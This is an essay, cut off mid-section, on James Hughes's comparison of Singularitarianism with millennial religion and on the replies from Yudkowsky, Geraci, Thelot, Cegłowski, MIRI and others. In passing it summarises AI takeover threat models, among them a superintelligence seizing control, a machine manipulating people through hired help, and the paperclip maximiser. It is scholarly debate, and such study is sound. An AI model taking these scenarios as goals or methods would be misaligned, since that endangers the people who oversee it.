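# James Hughes's reading of Singularitarianism as secular millennialism, and the replies

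## What Hughes argued in 2008

Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and a perfect one will replace it, often through the work of a redeemer. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but historians and sociologists apply it to movements in many cultures, some of them without a god. The Singularity, an idea from twentieth-century computing, is the point at which smarter-than-human machine intelligence improves itself so fast that the future becomes unpredictable. Singularitarians expect that point to come or, in a narrower sense, work to make it go well. Millennialists and Singularitarians both expect a total break in history, and writers have compared the two expectations since the 1990s.

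The American sociologist James Hughes compared Singularitarianism with millennialism in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008), a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. Hughes was a critic from within transhumanism, which holds that people should be free to use technology to extend their lives and abilities. He had been secretary and later executive director of the movement's main international body, the World Transhumanist Association, and had founded a think tank with Bostrom. In January 2002, he argued about millennialism on a mailing list with Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that hoped to bring the Singularity about safely. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Politics of Transhumanism,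 Singularitarianism and Nazis*, quoted a message in which Hughes confessed to millennial longings of his own and described the comparison as "a sociological observation not an epithet".

The chapter starts from research on how people perceive risk. In 1987 the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed that cultural outlooks such as egalitarianism and individualism affect how dangerous people think a technology is, and later studies supported him. Most of those studies dealt with fairly ordinary risks: handguns, nuclear power, genetically modified food and radiation from mobile phones. Hughes claims that a deeper set of biases affects people when they think about threats to the whole species, and that the history of millennial movements shows what those biases look like. He is therefore writing about the judgement of people who make or hear forecasts, and only indirectly about the forecasts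 themselves.

### Three types, and what each leaves for people to do

Christian theology distinguishes three positions on the Millennium, and Hughes thinks the distinction works outside Christianity too. He sorts the positions by the role human action plays in bringing about the perfect world.

Premillennialists believe that everything will get much worse first. In the Christian version, the Antichrist presides over a period of Tribulations, God takes the righteous from the Earth (the Rapture), and Christ then returns to defeat evil and judge the dead. People cannot change the date or the outcome, and believers can at most save souls in the meantime. Hughes's religious examples include the American followers of William Miller, a nineteenth-century lay scholar who matched current events to a prophetic timetable. The *Left Behind* novels have brought the same doctrine to a mass readership.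 Hughes's secular example is a reading of Marx in which the impersonal workings of capitalism first impoverish the world's people and then unite them in revolution, and revolutionaries need only explain to the workers what is happening.

Amillennialists believe the Millennium has already begun in some movement or institution, even though bad things still happen. They see their task as living within it and helping it spread. The early Church adopted Augustine's version of this doctrine, which held that the Kingdom of Heaven grows gradually in the hearts of believers in a church-ruled world, and that nobody may try to calculate when the end will come. Hughes's secular example is the orthodox Communist outside the Soviet Union or China who took Stalin's or Mao's regime for a paradise that all humanity would eventually share.

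Post-millennialists think people must accomplish certain things before the perfect world can arrive. Christians in the Social Gospel movement, for example, campaigned against slavery and alcohol as steps towards the Kingdom of God. Hughes names Marxism-Leninism as a secular example, in which the direction of history is more or less certain but the working class may wander for centuries until a revolutionary vanguard leads it. Marxism thus appears under all three types, because they describe attitudes to action and the same doctrine can support any of them.

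Hughes adds further definitions that apply across these types. Messianism, as he first introduces it, covers forms of millennialism in which human agency is central and believers fix on a particular leader or movement. Millenarianism, in his usage, relies on revolutionary violence to destroy the old order. Utopianism is the belief that historical trends lead inevitably to a wonderful outcome. Apocalypticism is the expectation that history will end in a cataclysm. Hughes excludes the mere belief that something very bad may happen, because most millennialists expect terrible events before good ones. Even Ragnarok, the Norse end of the world, leaves a new earth and a few survivors to enjoy it. He finds that the expectation of an ending with nothing after it became popular only in more secular times, as nuclear weapons, environmental destruction, plague and asteroids were added to the list of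 possible causes.

He adds in passing that long-term apocalypticism is now the dominant scientific worldview, since most scientists see no way for intelligent life to outlast the heat death of the universe. His use of the term therefore covers any cosmologist who accepts heat death, and nobody would take that as a reason to doubt the physics.

### The Singularity as a millennial story

Hughes attributes the idea of the Singularity to a 1993 paper by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who borrowed the word from the physics of black holes. Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, traces the idea further back to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human affairs. In the 1960s I. J. Good added the idea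 of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which in turn design even better ones. Vinge added a date; Hughes says he expected self-willed machine intelligence by 2023, while Crockford gives 2030 as his outer limit.

"Singularity" can mean the arrival of superhuman machine intelligence or exponential technological progress. Hughes grants that most Singularitarians talk about the first, but he leans towards the second, which he calls "more fundamental" and which suits his comparison better. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also uses the second sense. He starts from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months, and finds similar curves in genetics, miniaturisation and telecommunications. Yudkowsky had objected to a definition of this kind six years earlier, in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002). He said that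 outsiders favoured the picture of several technologies converging on a rupture, while the Singularity Institute meant only whatever follows from the rise of greater-than-human intelligence. Several of Hughes's points concern Kurzweil's curves and do not obviously apply to someone who expects an intelligence explosion without relying on them.

Hughes's optimistic example is Kurzweil, who sets the Singularity at 2045 and expects that trillions of tiny robots in the brain will extend people's minds, and that people will eventually upload those minds into machines. Kurzweil acknowledges that superintelligent machines might destroy humanity, but Hughes still finds him "uniformly utopian and enthusiastic". The chapter is meant to pick out this sort of gap between the danger Kurzweil admits and the mood in which he writes. Kurzweil's story also has an elect, because those who adopt life extension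 and cybernetics early will live long enough to upload, while the rest of humanity may miss the chance, which explains the nickname "Techno-rapture".

This "left behind" theme is clearest in the work of the computer scientist Hans Moravec. Moravec expects robots to supersede human beings, as children supersede parents, and some people to join them in expanding to the stars. He writes that an entity that cannot keep up with its neighbours will probably be eaten, and others will reuse its matter and energy; this may be the routine fate of humans who linger on Earth. Hughes reads the passage as Tribulations and damnation for late adopters and a utopia for the elect. The plot matches the Christian story but lacks its moral part, because Moravec's latecomers lose a competition for resources and nobody judges them.

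Hughes writes that most Singularitarians, like most millennialists, believe the decisive process runs independently of human choice. They consider wars, bans on technology, energy crises and incompetence unlikely to slow it much, and Kurzweil insists that his trends continued through wars, plagues and depressions. In response, Hughes cites technology writers, including Jaron Lanier, who argue that Kurzweil passes over trends that stalled because of design problems or slow adoption. He also mentions the technology writer Kevin Kelly's suggestion that predictors tend to date the great event within their own lifetimes. However, Hughes offers Kurzweil as his only example of "most Singularitarians" and cites no survey. Yudkowsky had disputed a similar generalisation, asking what Hughes supposed the staff of the Singularity Institute were doing, "knitting sweaters?", after Hughes wrote in 2002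 that the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no specific collective action.

Singularitarians respond to the comparison in different ways. Kurzweil printed a joke photograph of himself as a street prophet with a sign announcing that the Singularity is near. According to Hughes, most others angrily reject the comparison and insist that they are extrapolating from scientific evidence. Some later listed differences between the Singularity and the Rapture. John Smart, the founder of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, welcomes the comparison. In his "Global Brain" scenario, telecommunications link all human beings and machine intelligences into one collective mind. He likens this to the ideas of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who expected humanity to join in a shared sphere of mind and eventually unite with God at an "Omega Point".

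Hughes describes three types of millennialism but does not sort the Singularitarians into them. The closest he comes is calling the Omega Point "post-millennial". One could argue that Kurzweil's unstoppable curves make him a premillennialist, but it would be hard to find the Tribulations in his account. Crockford suggests that the optimistic view of technology could count as a form of post-millennialism, since human beings build the golden age themselves. Hughes seems to use the types as a set of historical patterns and to base his diagnosis on something else.

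### Four errors

Hughes lists four "dysfunctional manifestations" of millennialism. Two concern the outcome people expect. Utopian optimism, which he calls the manic error, exaggerates the prospect of a wonderful future, while apocalyptic pessimism, the depressive error, exaggerates the prospect of catastrophe. The other two concern human agency. Fatalist passivity is the belief that human action cannot change the expected outcome. Messianism, here an error rather than a type of movement, is the conviction that particular people, groups or projects have a unique role in securing the good outcome.

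Hughes says that optimism, pessimism, fatalism and messianism all lead people to underestimate what collective political action could do to bring the good future nearer or prevent the bad one. For fatalism this is true by definition. For messianism, his reason is that messianists want the public to approve of their own mission and have no interest in winning support for a policy. He gives no separate reason for optimism or pessimism, and the claim seems weakest for pessimism. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely but preventable has a strong motive to go into politics, and may well expect too much of it. Hughes's wording allows for some exceptions, since he says the dismissal of politics is "often" a symptom.

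Hughes also links impatience with politics to a readiness to accept authoritarian leaders who promise quick and far-sighted action. He adds that millennialists tend to divide the world into those who share their vision and those who do not, which loses them allies and, he warns, leads to violence in extreme cases. He proposes regulating whole fields of technology rather than treating particular scientists or companies as saviours or villains, since any of them may do both good and harm. He recommends that individual thinkers practise "historically informed cognitive therapy", in which they examine their own manic, depressive, fatalist or messianic reactions and ask whether these have led them to ignore alternative analyses.

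The list also works as advice for openly religious people. In *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, Cannon (2008) adapted it for his fellow Mormons that April. He countered utopian optimism by reminding them that in scripture the Millennium does not end evil. To counter fatalist passivity, he reminded them that some prophecies of disaster are warnings, which people should work to prove wrong.

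### Bioterrorism and the Y2K repairs

Hughes does not think that apocalyptic fear always does harm, and he makes the point with two cases from American public policy.

Hughes's negative example is spending on bioterrorism. As facts about the Soviet weapons programme emerged during the 1990s, officials grew anxious that terrorists might engineer new diseases, and the Clinton administration and Congress began large preparedness programmes. Public health advocates such as the journalist Laurie Garrett warned that the money would do far more good if spent on preventing and detecting emerging infections worldwide. The Bush administration went further in the same direction after the attacks of September 2001. Hughes thought these priorities were backwards because he judged pandemic influenza both more likely and deadlier than bioterrorism. He writes that apocalyptic fear was "arguably" to blame,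 together with the influence of neo-conservatives and biotechnology lobbies.

In 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published an essay calling on the world to voluntarily give up research in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology because their products, unlike guns, could copy themselves. Hughes treats Joy as Kurzweil's apocalyptic counterpart, who shared Kurzweil's beliefs about what was coming and when, and differed only on how it would turn out. In 2005 the two men condemned the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they saw as a recipe for a weapon. By the following year, a team at the US National Institutes of Health had used that genome to develop a vaccine against the strain.

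The good case was the "Y2K" problem. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s had stored years as two digits, and in the late 1990s writers began to warn that on 1 January 2000 computers would take the year for 1900 and that power plants, air traffic control and sewer gates would fail. Some Christians saw a sign of the End Times, and some secular survivalists bought generators and guns. Meanwhile governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and hundreds of thousands of engineers learned to rewrite decades-old code. The day passed quietly. Hughes reports that many analysts believe the repairs averted real failures, and the new equipment probably also raised productivity somewhat. He concedes that people still dispute whether the spending was necessary and that its scale may not have been right.

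That day may have been quiet because the repairs worked or because the danger was never great, and the outcome alone is not enough to tell which. Hughes also doesn't show how much of the spending was motivated by millennial feeling, since a bank with faulty software has ordinary reasons to fix it. Even if he is right about both cases, whether a response was a distortion or a success depends on the probability and severity of the threat, weighed against the cost of dealing with it. Apocalyptic feeling was present both times, so an official in 1998 could not have used it to decide which programme to fund. Hughes seems to see the difficulty, because right after complaining about bioterrorism he wonders whether there has been too little apocalyptic anxiety about natural plagues to make governments act.

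### What he left open

Hughes sets explicit limits in the chapter, and later users of the comparison have not always kept to them. He says he does not aim to assess the evidence for exponential change or for catastrophic risks. He distinguishes fear of a nuclear war that could end civilisation, which rests on a real possibility, from fear of a prophesied supernatural event, and he denies that all talk of utopia and catastrophe is millennialist fantasy.

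Hughes also allows that each of his four reactions is sometimes correct. Apocalyptic anxiety was "entirely warranted" during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and optimism about a new world order was understandable when the Cold War ended. He mentions Gandhi, Einstein and Hitler as individuals who played a unique part in history. Humanity would be powerless against a burst of gamma rays from colliding neutron stars, so a fatalist would be right about that threat. Somebody's thinking can therefore fit the pattern without being mistaken. Showing that it is mistaken requires an independent estimate of the risk, which Hughes does not supply for the Singularity.

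Finally, he thinks millennial energy is useful because it gives hope to people who have little and can push reluctant institutions into reform or precaution. He says the American civil rights movement benefited from it, and observes that movements of this kind did best when they pursued worldly goals by human means. The abstract of *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* opens by complaining that people sometimes dismiss discussion of new technologies as "ungrounded millennial hysteria", and Hughes wanted to defend the part of that discussion that was well grounded.

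Hughes had been harsher in earlier work. In the draft that Yudkowsky attacked in January 2002, he placed the roots of the Singularity idea in the "transcultural millenarian impulse" and described it as a techno-Rapture for alienated and relatively powerless enthusiasts. Two months later, in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) kept the techno-Rapture description but attributed only the idea's *popularity* to the appeal of apocalypse and redemption. He also wrote that, among millenarian movements, belief in the Singularity is "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument ...". His evidence that enthusiasts were powerless was thin. A note to *The Politics of Transhumanism* gives the incomes in a survey of one transhumanist mailing list: 30% of respondents earned under $10,000 a year, many of them presumably students, and 24% earned $100,000 or more. By 2008 his account of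 the Singularity no longer included the remark about powerless enthusiasts or the concession about rational argument.

### The "messianic" label

Hughes's later description of the chapter does not match its text. In 2012 he wrote that he had treated Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute in it as the "messianic" version of Singularitarianism, and had argued that their effort to build a machine to protect humanity was a form of magical thinking. The body of the printed chapter does not mention Yudkowsky, the institute, or the project of building a friendly superintelligence. Messianism is on the list of errors, but no Singularitarian is given as an example.

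An earlier draft might explain the mismatch. A version was online by April 2008, when Cannon quoted its abstract and listed its four errors, but neither name appears in what he reproduced. It is unclear whether a full draft contained the remark. Hughes may also have made it in a talk on the theme, *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* (2008), at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford.

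In the January 2002 message that Yudkowsky quoted, Hughes told him that his work seemed "very constructive" and classed him as a post-millennialist, someone who believes that the Millennium will come only if people work hard for it. Most millennialists, he added, are premillennialists, who expect the majority to perish. Yudkowsky replied that the Singularity needed no appeal to millennial traditions, and that he rejected such appeals as harmful when they came up on his own mailing list. Hughes's description of him hardly changed between 2002 and 2012, since a messianist also believes that the good outcome depends on what people do. But his judgment changed from constructive to magical, and the 2008 chapter does not contain the argument for that later judgment.

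## Whether likeness to religion counts against the belief

Writers who see a likeness between Singularitarianism and millennial religion have drawn three conclusions from it. Hughes took it as a warning of bias, and wanted people who expect the end or the perfection of the world to check their thinking for certain errors. Some critics go further and take it as a reason to disbelieve the forecast of a Singularity. Many defenders answer that it has no bearing on whether the forecast is true. Hughes's chapter gives little support to the critics who reject the forecast, because he declined to assess the evidence for it. Those critics still need to show how a belief's form or origins bear on whether it is true.

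### "The rapture of the nerds"

Readers usually credit the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. According to the SF Encyclopedia, a character in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) uses it for the Singularity, and Shalizi quotes it in his review of the book, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. MacLeod probably didn't coin it, though. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion with those two novelists, readers traced the phrase to MacLeod, and Stross replied that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere. Stross could not remember where, so the first use remains unknown.

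The comparison behind the phrase is older than MacLeod's novel. In December 1996, members of a transhumanist mailing list argued about "Singularity-worship". One objector wrote that there was no heaven and would be no Singularity. Another complaint was that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky, then 17, replied that he had formed his view by dealing with minds both cleverer and less clever than his own, "and not from the tradition of the Apocalypse".

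In 2012, Cory Doctorow and Stross published *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comic novel whose technophobic hero sits on a jury that decides which inventions to release. They had already used the title for a pair of linked novellas, and in *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)*, Doctorow and Stross (2004) admit that they "nicked" it from MacLeod. Neither wrote the novel as an attack. Doctorow said that parts of the Singularity story excited him as much as they excited its promoters, and Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater".

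Stross was harsher six years later in *dude you broke the future* (2018), where he described transhumanism as a "warmed-over Christian heresy" whose atheist followers had reinvented the religion they rejected. His evidence was how often the story of the Singularity seems to need a miracle to continue. This is partly an objection to missing mechanisms, which would count against the story whether or not it resembled Christianity.

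Others base the comparison on the wish to escape death. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* uses the phrase "rapture of the geeks" and links talk of uploading minds into computers to the long-standing hope of living for ever. First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, which appeared the day before a predicted Second Coming, lists similarities: both events happen at a specific moment, require faith, and offer hope that death will be defeated. The first is true of any event with a date. The last fits Kurzweil well, but a wish for immortality cannot explain why some people expect superintelligent machines to kill everyone.

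### Inherited themes

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci gives the fullest account of what the two have in common in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compares popular books on robotics, chiefly by Moravec and Kurzweil, with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. In the ancient texts, good people suffer in a corrupt world, God is about to defeat evil, and the faithful will receive glorified bodies in a new kingdom. In the robotics books, people suffer because their bodies learn slowly, forget and die. Evolution, instead of God, guarantees their release, after which they live for ever as software. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect future computers to resurrect the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Geraci calls these ideas "Apocalyptic AI" and says they result from the Jewish and Christian beliefs that pervade Western culture.

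Geraci uses Japan as a contrast. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in manufactured things as well as in trees and rivers, and Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood. Geraci sees this as a different mixture of religion and robotics, in which people welcome robots into ordinary life without needing an apocalypse. If people's expectations of machines vary with the local religion, something besides engineering evidence is shaping them, which is a serious point for the critics. But the two cultures differ in many other ways, and most of his Japanese examples concern how people receive robots. We can't learn from them whether Japanese engineers find the argument for an intelligence explosion less convincing than American ones do.

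Geraci does not dismiss the forecasts. He thinks the religious themes deserve public debate because they influence funding and policy, "whether or not they are plausible".

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, concludes that the likeness to religion makes warnings about AI "of less concern in the making of policy". Thelot divides the typical story of a catastrophic Millennium into six stages and finds all of them in talk about AI. People live in a soiled state, with imperfect and mortal bodies. A prophecy promises that technology will free them. Tribulation follows as workers lose their jobs, and then comes an existential risk, because a superintelligence might not share human values. Technologists act as the divine rescuer by solving the alignment problem, which means giving the machine the right values, and utopia follows. Thelot values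 the warnings mainly for the old, buried fears they reveal.

The match is looser than it looks. The ideas of bodily imperfection and promised release come mainly from optimists, while the "doomers" whom Thelot sets out to explain expect the machine to destroy humanity, leaving no one to enjoy the utopia. The six stages better fit people who fear destruction but expect abundance if alignment succeeds. Even they would much rather avoid the danger and don't think the good outcome requires it, whereas Thelot says the cataclysm is necessary in both stories.

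Thelot's template also fits cases where the warning would plainly matter. The essay's example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for the Earth, governments should check its orbit, however closely the announcement resembled Revelation. Thelot summarises Bostrom's reasons for fearing a loss of control over superintelligent machines, including the example of a machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips, but never says which of those reasons fails.

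Thelot makes a better point about who benefits. The people who describe the technological paradise are mostly rich, Western and male, and only those who can pay may be able to move their minds into machines. A reader can share that worry and still think the forecast is correct, and the worry is more urgent if it is.

### TESCREAL and Hughes's answer

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a related argument, but trace singularitarianism to twentieth-century eugenics. They give the same origin to six other outlooks and call the whole group TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism (an early, largely libertarian branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism looks to a human future in space, and rationalism here means the movement around Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning. Effective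 altruists try to do the most good with the resources they have, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the hope of perfecting humanity motivates the race to build machines with general intelligence.

Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in a 2023 essay, likening the attack to a conspiracy theory and defending a left-wing tradition of futurism. Hughes had set out much of the relevant history in 2012. He named the Marxist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal among the forerunners of transhumanism, and said that almost all present-day transhumanists insist on reproductive freedom and regard selective breeding as a foolish distraction. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the seven outlooks as one political programme. It is a weaker answer to the charge that transhumanism has roots in eugenics, since Julian Huxley, who popularised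 the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist.

In 2012 Hughes had himself called the Singularitarians a "millennialist spinoff sect" and traced transhumanist hopes back through the Enlightenment to religious prophecy. He could consistently reject the TESCREAL charge only because he did not think an idea's disreputable origins were enough to discredit it.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument holds that a belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it. Geraci and Thelot supply material for one, though neither sets it out in full. It would go like this:

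1. People expect the Singularity because they have absorbed a religious template, in which a corrupt world passes through catastrophe into paradise.
2. The template would lead them to expect it whether or not it was coming.
3. If a belief comes from a source that would have produced it regardless of the truth, and nothing else supports it, then the belief is unjustified.
4. Nothing else supports the expectation of the Singularity.
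5. So the expectation is unjustified.

Even if all of this is right, the Singularity may still happen. Someone who expects rain because of a horoscope has no good reason to expect it, but it may rain anyway. The argument can undermine a believer's confidence, but it gives critics no reason to be confident that the Singularity won't happen.

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion casts doubt on the fourth step, because it relies on claims about what machines could do, not on prophecy. Good may have been wrong, for instance if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. But a critic would have to show that by arguing about machine design, not about the religious upbringing of Good or his readers.

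Some parts of the Singularitarian outlook are more vulnerable to debunking than others. Kurzweil's idea of simulating the dead and his date of 2045 for the Singularity look like things a person might believe because they are consoling. The claim that a powerful machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous is much less consoling and does not depend on either. At least one critic makes a similar distinction, treating the sudden moment when a single superintelligence seizes control of history as the religious element and locating the real danger in a gradual process. In that process, companies hand more and more economic decisions to many automated systems, all of which maximise profit at the expense of human welfare. This worry is reasonable, but people who expect a sudden takeover do so because they expect rapid self-improvement, and calling their view religious does not answer that argument.

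### Proving that a secular idea has a religious ancestor

The debunking argument also depends on its first step, and historians have disputed claims of that kind since the 1960s. *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, a chapter of *Apocalypse without God*, reviews the dispute. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith claimed that the modern belief in progress was Jewish and Christian prophecy in secular form. Hans Blumenberg objected that prophecy describes an event that breaks into history from outside, while progress extends something already present in the world. He also thought critics used the language of secularisation to make modern ideas look illegitimate. The political theorist Judith Shklar argued that communism was not millennial at all, because it did not promise eternal salvation.

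These tests give mixed results for the Singularity. Kurzweil's curves clearly count as progress in Blumenberg's sense because he extends existing trends, even though he expects a rupture. By Shklar's test, the belief looks more like religion, because Kurzweil and Moravec offer their followers eternal life, which communists never did.

The chapter's main objection is that scholars often commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. They infer that a religious tradition influenced a text because the text contains the images such influence would produce. But those images could have another source, just as a driveway can be wet from a sprinkler rather than rain. One of the chapter's examples is an October 2001 speech in which President George W. Bush said terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves". Two scholars heard an allusion to the Book of Revelation, where the powerful hide in caves from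 God's anger, but the Taliban's actual use of caves is a simpler explanation.

*Apocalypse without God* therefore proposes that scholars should claim religious influence only where a secular writer explicitly refers to religious texts, figures or concepts. The rule will miss some real cases, because people do not always know or admit where their ideas come from. It divides the Singularitarians quite sharply. As Geraci points out, Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and writes of the need for a new religion. John Smart openly likens his scenario to Teilhard de Chardin's. Yudkowsky, however, explicitly denied the connection. His denial doesn't settle where his ideas came from, but it leaves the critic with only a resemblance as evidence.

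### How much a resemblance is worth

A critic could give up on ancestry and treat the resemblance itself as evidence. Perhaps forecasts that look religious are less likely to be true, whatever their origin. The size of the effect depends on how often true and false forecasts look that way:

odds after noticing the likeness = odds before × (share of true forecasts that look religious ÷ share of false forecasts that look religious)

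Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of false forecasts about the transformation of the world look religious, and 60% of true ones do. A forecast's likeness to religion would then multiply the odds that it is true by two-thirds, so someone who had given it a 10% chance should lower that to just under 7%. If the forecast were of a risk of human extinction, that drop would hardly change what a government ought to do. If only 5% of true forecasts looked religious, the same person should lower the chance to about 0.6%, and the critics would have a strong case.

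The higher figure seems more plausible for true forecasts. Religions promise health, plenty and escape from death because people want those things, and people with very powerful technology would use it to pursue them. A real threat to the whole species would also resemble the end of the world. Much of the likeness would therefore be there even if the forecast were sound.

### Ten claimed differences

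Some defenders say instead that the likeness is superficial. In 2012 Hughes quoted a list of ten differences from Wikipedia's page on Singularitarianism, and guessed that a Singularitarian had added it. According to the list, the Singularity and the Rapture share millenarianism and transcendence, but the Singularity differs in its rationalism, naturalism, uncertain outcome, human cause, dependence on human action, and basis in evidence. The other four listed differences are that it involves no privilege for insiders, religious trappings, revenge on non-believers, or anthropomorphism.

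Naturalism and human cause apply to all Singularitarians, who expect people to build the machines and don't expect a god to intervene. The uncertain outcome and the dependence on human action apply to Yudkowsky, whose institute existed to improve the outcome. They fit Kurzweil poorly, because he thinks his trends will continue through almost anything. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who expects a war or takeover by machines more than a paradise, has suggested that the laws of physics may make superintelligence inevitable.

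Hughes's "left behind" evidence concerns the privilege of insiders. He wrote that most Singularitarians in effect expect to be among the lucky, well-connected people who merge with superintelligence. Kurzweil and Moravec do favour early adopters, but access to the technology is what saves them, so a sceptic could upload in time while a devout Singularitarian without the money is left out. Others expect a friendly superintelligence to treat unmodified humans with compassion, and an unfriendly one would presumably kill believers too. Some defenders describe the charge that only believers will be saved as "pattern completion", in which people notice a few features of a religion and assume the rest. Hughes gave no survey to support his "most", so the charge applies to certain authors and may not apply much more widely.

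Even Moravec's latecomers suffer no revenge, since nobody punishes them for unbelief. Religious trappings do appear on the fringes of Singularitarianism, where one Facebook group asked members to message friends or strangers about the Singularity at 20:45 on the first day of every month, in honour of the year 2045. Singularity writers vary in how much they anthropomorphize. Moravec calls future robots our children, while Yudkowsky complained in 1996 that whenever he read Vinge's descriptions of superhuman minds, he saw only Vinge's own mind.

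The remaining items on the list, rationalism and a basis in evidence, should not be there, because the quality of the evidence is itself in dispute. William Miller's followers also believed they had worked out their date from evidence.

### Facts before psychology

Yudkowsky gave the best-known general reply in 2008, at the end of his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which comes directly after Hughes's. After describing many biases that affect judgements of risk, he warned readers against using them to attack opponents. He wrote that every true idea that makes people uncomfortable will fit the pattern of at least one psychological error. He therefore argued that critics should show an opponent's mistakes of fact before alleging a psychological error, and that if there are no mistakes of fact that matter, the psychology doesn't matter either. He thought a little knowledge of psychology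 tempts people to interfere in technical arguments they do not understand.

This is a good rule for people who can follow the technical argument, and believers have to meet it too. In his 1996 message, Yudkowsky gave reasons unrelated to religion, but they were poor. He described reading a brilliant author, Douglas Hofstadter, and finding some programming tasks suddenly easier, and concluded, "It follows that there will be a Singularity." He then told his opponents that all their arguments came from a "merely human mind", a reply that could be used against any objection. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* reminded readers of the long history of salvation beliefs among clever outsiders, then declared a Singularity highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He feared that weapons of mass destruction would spread, which gave him reason to hope for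 superhuman help but not to expect it.

The rule is harder to apply for people who cannot judge the technical argument, including most voters and officials. They have to decide whom to trust, so a forecaster's motives and habits of mind are relevant even before anyone has found an error. Similarly, a patient who can't evaluate a surgeon's reasoning may sensibly ask whether the surgeon is paid by the operation. If so, the patient might have reason to get a second opinion, but still wouldn't know whether the operation was necessary.

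## Whether failed prophecies count against warnings about AI

People who announce the end of the world have a terrible record. William Miller's followers expected Christ to return in 1844, others have named dates before and since, and every date has passed without the world ending. A critic can therefore grant that likeness to religion proves nothing by itself, and still argue that warnings about AI belong to a kind of claim that has always turned out false. This argument takes the outside view, which means judging a claim by how similar claims have turned out and setting aside the reasoning behind it.

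### Visitors in robes

The best-known version is Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski in Zagreb, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He asks his audience to imagine that robed visitors come to the door, announce that a UFO will arrive in two years, and after an hour's conversation seem to have an irrefutable case. But the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and Cegłowski thinks the listener should trust those signs of a cult over the argument. He sees similar signs in people who fear that a self-improving machine will destroy humanity. He calls their belief "Religion 2.0", in which atheists build a God, feel that they must act at once, and need money. The talk still has admirers, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) presented it to new readers this June.

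Cegłowski doesn't count failed prophecies. Most of his outside arguments concern what the belief does to believers, such as making rich men think they are Batman. Those are reasons to keep believers away from power, but they have little bearing on whether the machines are dangerous. He also makes eleven objections to the substance of the belief. One is that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, could not persuade a cat to get into a carrier, so a brilliant machine without a body might be equally unable to control people.

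The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It replied that a machine with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier. It conceded what Cegłowski had only implied, that most people who expected the world to transform soon were wrong and often harmed themselves. But it argued that many people had also wrongly believed they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. MIRI's other example is Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder it credits with saving a billion lives. MIRI argued that if he had predicted this, anyone taking the outside view would have rejected his claim along with everyone else's.

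Both examples were chosen with hindsight. Someone who bet against every would-be aviator before 1903 would have won nearly every time. MIRI answers that missing the rare true case does little harm when experiments are easy to run, but not when a single miss is fatal. That seems right, but it applies to everyone who predicts extinction, so it justifies checking their arguments but not believing them.

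Cegłowski's own opening story supports judging a warning on its merits. In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic test could set fire to the atmosphere, and they settled the question by calculation, without considering how often people had wrongly predicted the end of the world. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions, whereas nobody understands minds nearly as well. This is a fair objection to confident warnings about AI, but it applies equally to confident reassurances.

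His better point is about people who can't check the arguments themselves. He borrows it from the writer Scott Alexander, who as a young man read several crackpot histories of the world, found each convincing, and then noticed that they contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that finding a theory convincing was poor evidence that it was true. MIRI accepts much the same standard, saying that a useful argument must be more persuasive when its conclusion is true than when it is false. If listeners would be persuaded either way, the argument should not change their minds, and they have only the outside view to go on.

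### An illustration with 200 failures

Laplace's rule of succession turns a record into a probability. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it gives the next trial this chance of success:

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

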